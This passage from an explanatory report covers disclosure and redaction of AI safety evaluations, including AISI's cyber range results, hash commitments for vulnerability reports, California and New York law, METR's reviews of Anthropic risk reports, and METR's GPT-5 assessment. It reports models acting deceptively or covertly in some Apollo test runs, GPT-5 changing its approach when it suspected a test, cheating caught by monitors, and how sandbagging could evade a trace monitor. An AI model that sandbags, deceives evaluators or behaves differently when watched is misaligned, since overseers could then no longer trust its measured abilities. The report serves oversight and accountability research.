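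A reader can do some checking with these numbers alone. The margin of error for a score p on n questions is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

so a model that answered half of the 107 text questions correctly would have a margin of about 9.5 percentage points either way. A five-point gap between two such models could easily be luck. With all 279 questions, the margin would shrink to about 5.9 points.

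The reader also needs to know the method, because Beam's results cover only the text questions and can't be directly compared with another model's score on the full benchmark. The test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish, so a high score doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

Without the questions, though, a reader can't tell why the experts scored so low. The questions may require practical knowledge that few people have. Some could also be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, and a model might then beat the experts just by answering as the question writers would. The expert review makes this less likely, but an outside virologist would have to see the questions to rule it out.

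There are still two good reasons to keep the questions and answers private. If experts get only about a fifth of the questions right, the full set with answers is a collection of rare know-how, even if no single item is hazardous. Developers could also train models on published answers, by accident or on purpose. The secrecy is only partial, because somebody had to give Beam the text questions, and anyone who runs the test could leak it.

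The case for secrecy is stronger for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which the Beam report also describes. Biosecurity experts chose the pathogens in that test for their potential use in biological weapons, so an attacker might learn from even an innocuous question which problems are worth solving.

### What AISI disclosed about Zero Energy

Records of a cybersecurity test can be more dangerous than a list of questions, because the model may work out an attack that nobody knew about. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people or models can practise attacks. Designers often plant a route in a range for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy has none (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

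AISI published many details of its method. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Each model started on one machine with no login details for the company's systems and received only its objective, which was to take administrative control of the research systems.

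The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and the times and costs from Zorz.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, despite the small sample. If a model's true success rate were p, the chance of 12 straight successes would be p¹², which is below 5% for any p under about 78%. So GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably at least about 78%.

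An attacker can use the same figures to learn which models are capable enough to be worth misusing, and that almost anyone could afford to misuse them. But AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). An ordinary customer would have to get past those safeguards first.

AISI also disclosed several ways the test was easier than a real attack. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small, had no real users and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

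The most important caveat is that AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. Someone who saw only "12 of 12" would overestimate what the models had done. Disclosing the mistake created almost no security risk, because the fault was in AISI's own simulation, not in a real network. This example shows why a test's method should be published even when its items should be withheld.

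AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is what many organisations most need to know. A count of successes also doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, gave a better measure of partial progress because it had 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Partial scores like these can warn of a dangerous ability before any model fully has it. Zero Energy has no planted route, so it presumably has no fixed list of steps to count.

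The lack of a planted route also makes the transcripts more sensitive. A transcript from a range with planted weaknesses mostly reveals what the designers put there. In Zero Energy, the models did original research on how to get through hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. In the passage that Zorz quotes from the technical report, AISI describes this work in general terms, as forming hypotheses and testing them with experiments. Defenders can learn from this description what kind of skill the models have, without attackers learning how to repeat the attack. Full transcripts would show how much the router mistake helped, but they might also contain techniques that work against real companies running the same software.

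Many defenders don't need the transcripts. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A company can do that knowing only that models can now break into well-defended networks.

### Coordinated disclosure and the PHP leak

Security researchers had to decide how much to reveal about dangerous findings long before language models existed. Their usual answer is coordinated disclosure, which delays publication of a software flaw until users can protect themselves. It works like this:

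1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software.
2. They agree on a period of secrecy, called an embargo, while the maintainers write and test a fix.
3. The maintainers release the fix, and the details become public at the same time or later.

The finder usually sets a deadline too, so that maintainers can't ignore the report indefinitely. Anthropic allows 90 days plus another 45.

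In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, leaked despite an embargo, a day before the scheduled disclosure and fixes (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The flaws allowed an attacker to run code on a server without logging in. After a leak like this, attackers know there are flaws to look for before defenders can install a fix.

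The leak also put pressure on companies that already had the fixes. One of them, Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, shipped them before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified this by citing reports that attackers were already using the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that shipping early was the wrong decision. An early fix protects the company's own customers, but anyone who obtains it can compare the old code with the new and work out where the flaw is, which puts everyone still waiting for the official fix at greater risk.

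The leak doesn't explain everything that went wrong. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes and apparently before the leak, so someone may have found a flaw independently or heard about it earlier. Even this is uncertain if Barnes is right about the exploit reports, and the attempts may not have succeeded.

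Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. Coordinated disclosure has this weakness even when everyone keeps the secret, because releasing a fix also reveals the flaw to people who haven't installed it. The release set off a worldwide rush to update servers, which *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes as a crisis. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), some operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had taken effect.

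AI has made the time between a security fix's publication and its installation more dangerous. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers describe giving the model only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it. The model turned these into working attacks without further help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. The researchers advise organisations to install updates faster.

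Coordinated disclosure suits transcripts of cyber tests better than it suits virology questions. The details of a software flaw do much less harm once most people have installed a fix, so AISI could in principle publish more about Zero Energy later. Nobody can release a fix for a pathogen in the same way, so a troubleshooting tip that is too dangerous to publish in 2025 may be just as dangerous ten years later, and there would be no clear time to lift an embargo on it.

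### Proving possession with a hash

While an embargo lasts, outsiders have to take the finder's word about what it found. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software with Claude Mythos Preview. It stated that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Anthropic, 2026). But over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of them. They acknowledged that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify".

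Their partial solution was to publish cryptographic hashes of some of the unreleased reports. As with the fingerprints that can tie an encrypted trace to its conversation, even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash. The procedure, called a commitment, has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw and calculates its hash, h = H(report).
2. It publishes h and keeps the report secret.
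3. After the embargo, it publishes the report.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash of the published report and check that it equals h.

This works because the function, SHA-3, is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse, so h doesn't reveal the report. Anthropic also can't wait to see which flaws turn up and then write a report that matches h. The April hashes are 224 bits long, and finding two files with the same hash would take about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts. If the published report matches the hash, Anthropic must have had that exact file when it published the hash.

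A published hash keeps a file secret only if the file's contents are hard to guess. If the booking assistant's developer published the hash of a diner's four-digit PIN, anyone could hash all 10,000 possible PINs and see which one matched. A long technical report could be worded in too many ways for anyone to try them all, and adding a random string to a shorter file before hashing it prevents this kind of guessing.

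A hash doesn't show what a file contains, and Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that the files could be empty. Until Anthropic publishes a report, readers can't tell whether it describes a real flaw, how serious the flaw is, or whether it duplicates another entry. Even after publication, a matching hash doesn't show that a model found the flaw without human help. The April post included hashes for only a small number of reports, so the claim of thousands of flaws rested on other evidence. Security contractors had manually reviewed 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly for 89% and were within one level for 98%.

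Commitments also leave room for selection. A company could publish a hundred hashes, open the ten that turned out to be impressive and never mention the rest. Anthropic has since set up a public ledger that makes this harder. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard, and each entry becomes more informative in stages:

| Stage | What the public sees |
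|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | the hash and the date of the commitment |
| After it reports the flaw | the status, severity ratings and date of discovery as well |
| When the disclosure period ends | the affected project, type of flaw and identifier as well |

If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay in the ledger, marked as withdrawn, so readers can count how often this happens. The dates alone don't prove when a hash existed, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. For proof, an outsider would need a copy of the ledger from that time.

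The dashboard also reports outside checks on whether the flaws are real, which a hash can't show. Six security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. Anthropic engaged the firms, so they aren't fully independent, but unlike a reader of the hashes, they could reproduce the flaws. Maintainers had received reports of 5,087 flaws by November. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of these directly, without this outside review, and some of those may be false alarms.

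Maintainers provide a further check, since they have little reason to fix a flaw that doesn't exist. To Anthropic's knowledge, they had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, about 12%, mostly because fixes take a long time. With so few fixed, publishing everything to satisfy sceptical readers would have exposed the users of thousands of unpatched programs and components.

The same technique could work for AI evaluations more generally. AISI could publish a hash of its Zero Energy transcripts now and release the transcripts once software companies had fixed or otherwise dealt with any weaknesses in them. Readers would then know that nobody had edited the transcripts in the meantime. The technique would be less useful for the virology test, because its makers may never be able to publish the questions. A hash could still help show that two developers had used the same questions, provided that someone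 trustworthy checked both copies against it.

### Whether published details help attackers

The Mythos Preview case gives people who want more detail a good argument. A company that warns its model is dangerous is also advertising that the model is capable, and customers and governments can't separate the warning from the advertising if the report is vague. The Zero Energy result would have been misleading without mention of the router mistake. Secrecy can also protect a weak test from criticism. Casper and colleagues warn that developers have incentives to limit auditors' access, and that concern also applies to published results.

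Those who want less detail published can point to how quickly models now turn information into attacks. Carlini and colleagues considered it irresponsible to describe unfixed flaws, and in biology there may be no fix. A publisher also can't withdraw detail once it is out, though it can always add more later.

There is good evidence that published software fixes and descriptions of known attacks can help someone build an attack, but this evidence does not concern AI evaluations. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built attacks from code changes. They also mention a few cases in which they asked the model to exploit known flaws in Linux and it referred to walkthroughs that others had published. An attacker may therefore benefit from a published walkthrough without reading it, because a model can supply what it learned from one.

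This evidence supports keeping working techniques secret while they are still dangerous. It gives much less reason to withhold a score, a list of caveats or a description of which defences were missing. Describing a test's method can help an attacker in some cases, such as when a tester explains how it got around a model's safeguards. But Anthropic described its method for finding flaws quite openly. The method amounted to giving an agent a program's source code, asking it to find a vulnerability and having another copy of the model check the result. Anthropic relied on restricting access to the model, since anyone with access could have thought of the method.

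Carlini and colleagues also published full technical accounts of some flaws that maintainers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Specialists could check these accounts and use them to judge the model's ability, but they couldn't tell whether the examples were typical, because Anthropic chose which ones to describe. To find out, someone outside the company would have to examine a random sample of the unpublished findings, under the kind of controlled access that auditors use. A law that lets developers withhold details for security reasons leaves the same gap unless someone checks that the reasons apply.

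### When test answers become training data

Publishing test items has a cost even if no attacker reads them. Developers train models on text from the web, so a model may see the questions and answers before it takes the test, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked in this way and the model gets all of those right. If it would otherwise score p, its observed score is

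c + (1 − c)p.

A model that would otherwise score 40% would get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% if one question in five had leaked.

SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in open-source programs, was especially vulnerable to this because the faults and their fixes were already public. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the test had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions. Publishing test items makes them easier to train on, but it also lets anyone look for faulty checks. Only the few people who have the private virology questions can look for wrong answers in the key.

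A memorised answer in a test of dangerous capabilities is poor evidence that the model could solve a new problem, but it can still indicate a real risk, because the model can repeat it to a user who wants to cause harm. Training on published test questions can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer could teach the model to refuse those questions or get them wrong, and the model might still answer slightly different ones.

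Carlini and colleagues avoided contamination by switching from known flaws to undiscovered ones, which can't have been in the training data. But each flaw can be used only once, because its details eventually go online. Writers of virology questions can't replace their questions as easily. They could publish a small sample for outside experts to criticise and keep the rest private. If a model then did much better on the sample than on private questions of similar difficulty, it had probably seen the sample before.

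## Redacted safety reports and who checks the redactions

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes AI developers publish safety documents and lets them black out parts. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to compare the published version with the original. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic invited an outside reviewer to make that comparison for some of its reports. The EU's highest court gave regulators and judges a similar job in a case about a refused phone contract.

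### What California developers must publish and may hide

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers, meaning companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model or substantially change an old one. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a framework explaining how it manages such risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

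A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the unredacted information for five years. In a summary of a hacking test, for example, it could black out the name of a program with an unfixed flaw and note that it had removed one product name for public safety. But it only has to describe a redaction as far as the reasons for it allow, so readers may learn very little when even a description would be risky.

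The listed grounds protect the developer and the public, but none specifically protects the people whose data a model handles. A developer that quoted a real user's conversation would have to rely on the last ground, compliance with other laws, to remove the user's name.

No state official automatically receives the unredacted documents. California's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of large developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days of discovering them. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Martinez, in a law review post, points out that the right to redact covers only published documents, which could create a problem for a developer that has promised to keep a business partner's secrets. The summaries seem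 unlikely to cause much trouble, though, because a developer can leave a secret out of a summary without having to mark a redaction.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The attorney general could presumably demand the unredacted report during a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a redaction. An employee might provide that reason, since the law protects staff who work on these risks and report violations. As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

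A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have provided an outside check through annual third-party audits from 2030 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The legislature dropped the audits before passing the law.

### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act went through similar changes. An early State Senate version would have let the state's attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request. A later version gave two state bodies access to the originals and required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers then rewrote the act to resemble California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version has no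 third-party audit. The officials' right to see the originals seems to have been removed too. Developers must still describe and justify their redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The EU takes nearly the opposite approach. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office unredacted copies of their safety framework and of a report on each of their riskiest models. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove from them sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

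| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Public sees | framework and transparency reports, with redactions described | much the same | summaries, where necessary |
| Regulator receives | summaries of internal-use assessments, and incident reports within 15 days | similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | unredacted framework and model reports, and incident reports |
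| Who holds the original | the developer | the developer | the developer and the AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Nobody could have broken the New York act yet, given the start date reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In California, readers can see that a passage is missing, but no official is responsible for telling them whether the removal was justified. In Europe, an official can read the passage, but the public summary needn't show that anything is missing. Sending the regulator the original and marking the gaps in the public copy would be a simple way to combine the two approaches. The regulator would still need staff with the time and expertise to compare the two versions, and permission to publish their conclusions.

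### What METR saw in 2025

No law required the best-documented comparison of a full report with its redacted copy. In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for reports that its own safety policy might later require. The report concluded that sabotage risk, meaning the risk that the autonomous actions of Anthropic's models could contribute to a later catastrophe, was very low but not negligible. Anthropic showed drafts, with and without redactions, to METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

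METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) evaluates the redactions by four questions:

1. What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Do Anthropic's public reasons for removing it hold up?
3. Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Does any redaction matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

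Anthropic's cuts were fairly small, covering technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research has got. It said the cuts were meant to prevent misuse or protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that everything removed fell under one of these reasons, and that publishing it would have added little to transparency or safety, or even done harm. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers who can't see the original know that the unmarked paragraphs are complete.

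METR objected to one omission. To argue that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Anthropic relied partly on how much more "effective compute" had gone into it. This figure combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods:

increase in effective compute = increase in computing × increase in efficiency.

For example, if a company used three times as much computing and made its methods twice as efficient, its effective compute would increase sixfold. The size of this increase is relevant to safety because a modest one makes a sudden leap in ability less likely. It is also valuable to a rival, who could combine it with an estimate of the company's computing to work out how much its methods have improved.

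METR asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed. The final report says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate but omits the estimate itself, and it adds some details about how Opus 4 differs from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR thought it was right to withhold the figures, although these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. A redaction can therefore be justified and still remove something a reader needs. The reader has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR had to rely on Anthropic's because it could not directly verify the estimates.

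Besides the two copies, METR received an internal review, data from earlier tests and written answers to a list of questions. It also asked for private interviews with employees who hadn't seen those answers. By publication it had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

One of those questions led to an important correction to the report. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the content of the models' reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Comparing the redacted and unredacted drafts could not have revealed this, because Anthropic didn't know it when it wrote them.

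METR's list of objections fell from 23 to 12 over the two months of the review, and METR agreed with the overall conclusion. An outside commentary, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, calls this kind of redaction "a great way to do risk reports without leaking sensitive information". That seems fair, but the commentary also describes METR as having verified the claims that rested on the confidential evidence. METR verified only some of them and took others, such as the compute estimates, largely on trust.

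### How the 2026 reviews changed the practice

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. This time it explained each redaction in a footnote, so METR could check each reason separately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the five redactions broadly justified but disagreed with some details. Four of the footnotes cited intellectual property. One of those four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic had also indicated. The fifth footnote cited public safety, and METR thought it should have mentioned operational security too. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself.

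These are small errors, but they would be hard to find under SB 53. A Californian reader would see the label but could not tell that the redacted passage contained no intellectual property.

METR also began to show readers where private information had changed its assessment. It marked three objections as resolved by private correspondence, and explained that it had reduced the severity of another for the same reason. In one of the three cases, Anthropic's report had described a test result as too unreliable to use without giving the result, which METR thought readers should know. Anthropic told METR privately that the model had scored low, and then added information to the report. Anthropic could therefore have published this from the start, and because it had left it out, there was no redaction for anyone to question.

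METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one of Anthropic's revision. The second has two fewer significant objections and six fewer minor ones. METR (2026) recommends reading the first, which shows what was wrong with the report before METR reviewed it. If METR had published only the second, the original report would have seemed to need less correction than it did.

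The same review shows how much control Anthropic had over what METR could say. Both organisations had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read the review before publication. Anthropic made no changes in 2025, but in 2026 METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how training had changed between two models. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR attributes this veto to the process still being a pilot and wants to eliminate it. METR was free to tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, which was a partial safeguard because outsiders would probably have noticed if no review had appeared.

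The third review, published in May, covered another Anthropic report's section on the risk that AI could automate research and development. The section had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including an internal survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

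The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one participant had never directly answered the question. A more accurate report would have said so, and added that the other 15 put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up conversation.

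Readers of the published result also couldn't tell how little the answers showed. The lowest option was "below 50%", so 15 people who thought the chance was 1% would have produced the same result as 15 who thought it was 45%. METR had seen the questionnaire, so it could explain this to readers who hadn't. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and it judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

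METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey claim, and again published reviews of both the existing and the expected version. METR (2026) promised to update its review if the published wording differed in a way that affected its opinions. This precaution is sensible because a developer could otherwise get approval for one text and publish another.

External review has not become routine. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, could have requested an external review but had not.

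### A refused phone contract

The METR reviews happened because a company agreed to them, but European data protection law gives a person affected by an automated decision a right to an explanation even if a company would prefer to keep its method secret. The EU's Court of Justice clarified that right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, and CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, but the company argued that trade secrecy limited what it had to tell her.

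The court held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm (CMS, *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making*, 2025), and doing so wouldn't be enough, because most people would learn nothing from a complicated formula.

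One acceptable kind of explanation might be to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Suppose a company adds up a score from a person's income, age, number of recent moves and so on, each multiplied by a weight, and refuses anyone who scores below a threshold t:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ < t.

It could tell CK that she would have got the contract with €200 more monthly income, or with one fewer move in the past two years. She could then check whether it had counted her moves correctly, without seeing the weights.

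Even this reveals a little of the secret. An exact statement of the change she needed identifies one combination of inputs that scores exactly t. With n inputs, n suitably different statements would usually be enough to work out the relative weights, so five customers who compared their letters might reconstruct a five-input formula. Real scoring systems are often more complicated, and a company could give rounded figures. But the example shows that a company can have good reason to worry about explanations, though less for one customer's letter than for thousands.

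Explanations can expose other people too. If the company justified CK's score by comparing her with customers her age in her street, she might recognise her neighbours. Shokri and colleagues found a similar problem with explanations that show the training records behind a decision.

The court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts that this will burden the authorities and leave questions about when and how companies should consult them. The judgment also affected an Austrian provision, discussed in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, that generally denied access where it would endanger a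 trade secret. National law can't decide the outcome in advance like that, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

The ruling covers automated decisions about individuals that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it doesn't apply to safety reports. A refused phone contract qualified, but a refused restaurant table probably wouldn't. The ruling could matter for reasoning models that make such decisions. A company might want to send the person the model's reasoning trace as the explanation, but traces often leave out what influenced an answer, so a trace alone may not describe the procedure the company applied.

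### Who chooses the checker and what it may say

People who want to reconcile transparency with secrecy often propose letting an independent party read the unredacted report. The METR reviews are a good test of that idea, though they involve only one developer and one reviewer. When METR compared the redacted and unredacted copies, it found no serious abuse, only imprecise labels and a few details that Anthropic could have disclosed. The more important problems, such as the pressure on reasoning traces and the inaccurate survey claim, emerged because METR could ask questions and request evidence that wasn't in either copy. However, knowing that METR would read the originals may have discouraged Anthropic from making unjustified cuts.

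A right to see the unredacted report is useful but too narrow, because a developer can leave out what it wants to hide instead of redacting it. A reviewer also needs to be able to ask what the report omits, and readers need to know which questions the reviewer asked and which ones the developer refused to answer.

Anthropic chose METR for each of these reviews. METR's policy is not to accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked a review could choose another reviewer next time. The May review judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests that METR hasn't softened its conclusions to keep that access. A less established reviewer might find it harder to be as critical.

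A developer's power to block a review is a problem even if no developer uses it, because the public can't tell whether any reviews are missing. Suppose reviewers would severely criticise 20 of every 100 reports, and developers blocked half of those 20 reviews. The public would see 90 reviews, 10 of them severe, and conclude that about 11% of reports had serious problems instead of 20%. If reviewers may announce each review when it starts, people can at least count the missing ones. It would be better to let developers remove only specific secrets and to require reviewers to publish how many passages the developer removed.

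New York's law offers one possible way to fund a reviewer that developers don't choose. As Gluck describes, it charges large developers a share of the cost of the state office that oversees them, so they pay for the office but can't switch to another reviewer. If the office's existing power to make rules lets it ask for unredacted reports, it could check a sample of redactions each year and publish the results. If not, the legislature would have to restore the access it removed from the act.

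Officials may lack METR's technical knowledge, and a developer may fear that a document it sends to the state will leak or turn up in a lawsuit. Judges are used to weighing one person's interest against specific secrets, as an authority or court had to do in CK's case, but deciding whether a detail about training data would help a rival or a terrorist requires different expertise. A regulator could appoint a technical reviewer such as METR but decide for itself what the reviewer sees and publishes. The developer would pay through the levy and could object to particular disclosures but not veto them.

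The duty to keep originals for five years would also be more useful if outsiders could check that nobody had altered them. A developer could allow this by publishing a hash of the unredacted report on the day it releases the redacted one, as Anthropic does with its reports of software flaws.

Even an unredacted report may be inaccurate. METR read Anthropic's compute estimates in full but couldn't confirm them, because it would also have needed access to the company's systems and records.

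## Audits through tiered access and secure enclaves

To check a developer's claims directly, an auditor needs access to the model, its reasoning or the company's records. Tiered access gives groups different levels of access according to need and trust. OpenAI, for example, shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning traces, but it let two outside evaluators read traces from GPT-5, released in August 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had rate-limited access, and METR could read traces in some of its assessments. OpenAI has also given the UK's AISI models with some guardrails removed, prototypes of its safeguards, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors.

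These arrangements depend on trusting the people who get access. A secure enclave could replace some of that trust. It is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the operator can't read and whose code outsiders can verify.

### Three weeks with GPT-5

METR tested whether the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. According to OpenAI's system card, a safety document about the model, the work took three weeks, and OpenAI shared all the key background information METR requested. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development, seriously mislead researchers about its abilities, or copy itself and operate beyond human control. METR expected the same to hold after some further development.

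Part of the evidence was GPT-5's time horizon, which METR estimated at 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3. By this estimate, GPT-5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person 2 hours 15 minutes. The figure is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, looks less dangerous than it is, and its answers alone may not show whether a failure was deliberate.

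METR therefore had a monitor based on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, review 789 runs. It found no clear evidence of sandbagging. How much this proves depends on the monitor. If GPT-5 sandbagged in a share p of runs and the monitor caught a share d of those cases, the chance of catching none in 789 independent runs would be

(1 − pd)^789.

With a perfect monitor, this chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.4%. With one that catches half the cases, p must exceed about 0.8%. If the traces give no sign of sandbagging, d is zero and more runs don't help.

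METR's staff also read some traces themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach to suit the type of evaluation. It correctly identified METR's task in one run but guessed wrong in others. Apollo found covert or deceptive actions, preceded by deceptive reasoning in the traces, in about 4% of its own test runs. GPT-5 showed less awareness of being tested in those runs, which suggests it behaved somewhat better when it suspected an evaluation.

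The traces mainly made METR more confident in its measurements. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the automated review detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

GPT-5's reasoning traces couldn't show whether training had taught the model to leave things out of them, so METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". OpenAI replied, among other things, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR found this helpful but still had to take OpenAI's word for it. Anthropic gave METR a similar assurance about its own models in 2025 and later had to correct it.

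METR also pointed out that its access came late. The risks it studied can arise when a company uses a model internally or a thief steals the weights, so if METR had found a serious danger, the best time to deal with it would already have passed.

### What OpenAI could review

The traces came from METR's own test tasks, so reading them exposed OpenAI's secrets but not its customers' conversations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists METR's GPT-5 report among the publications reviewed this way.

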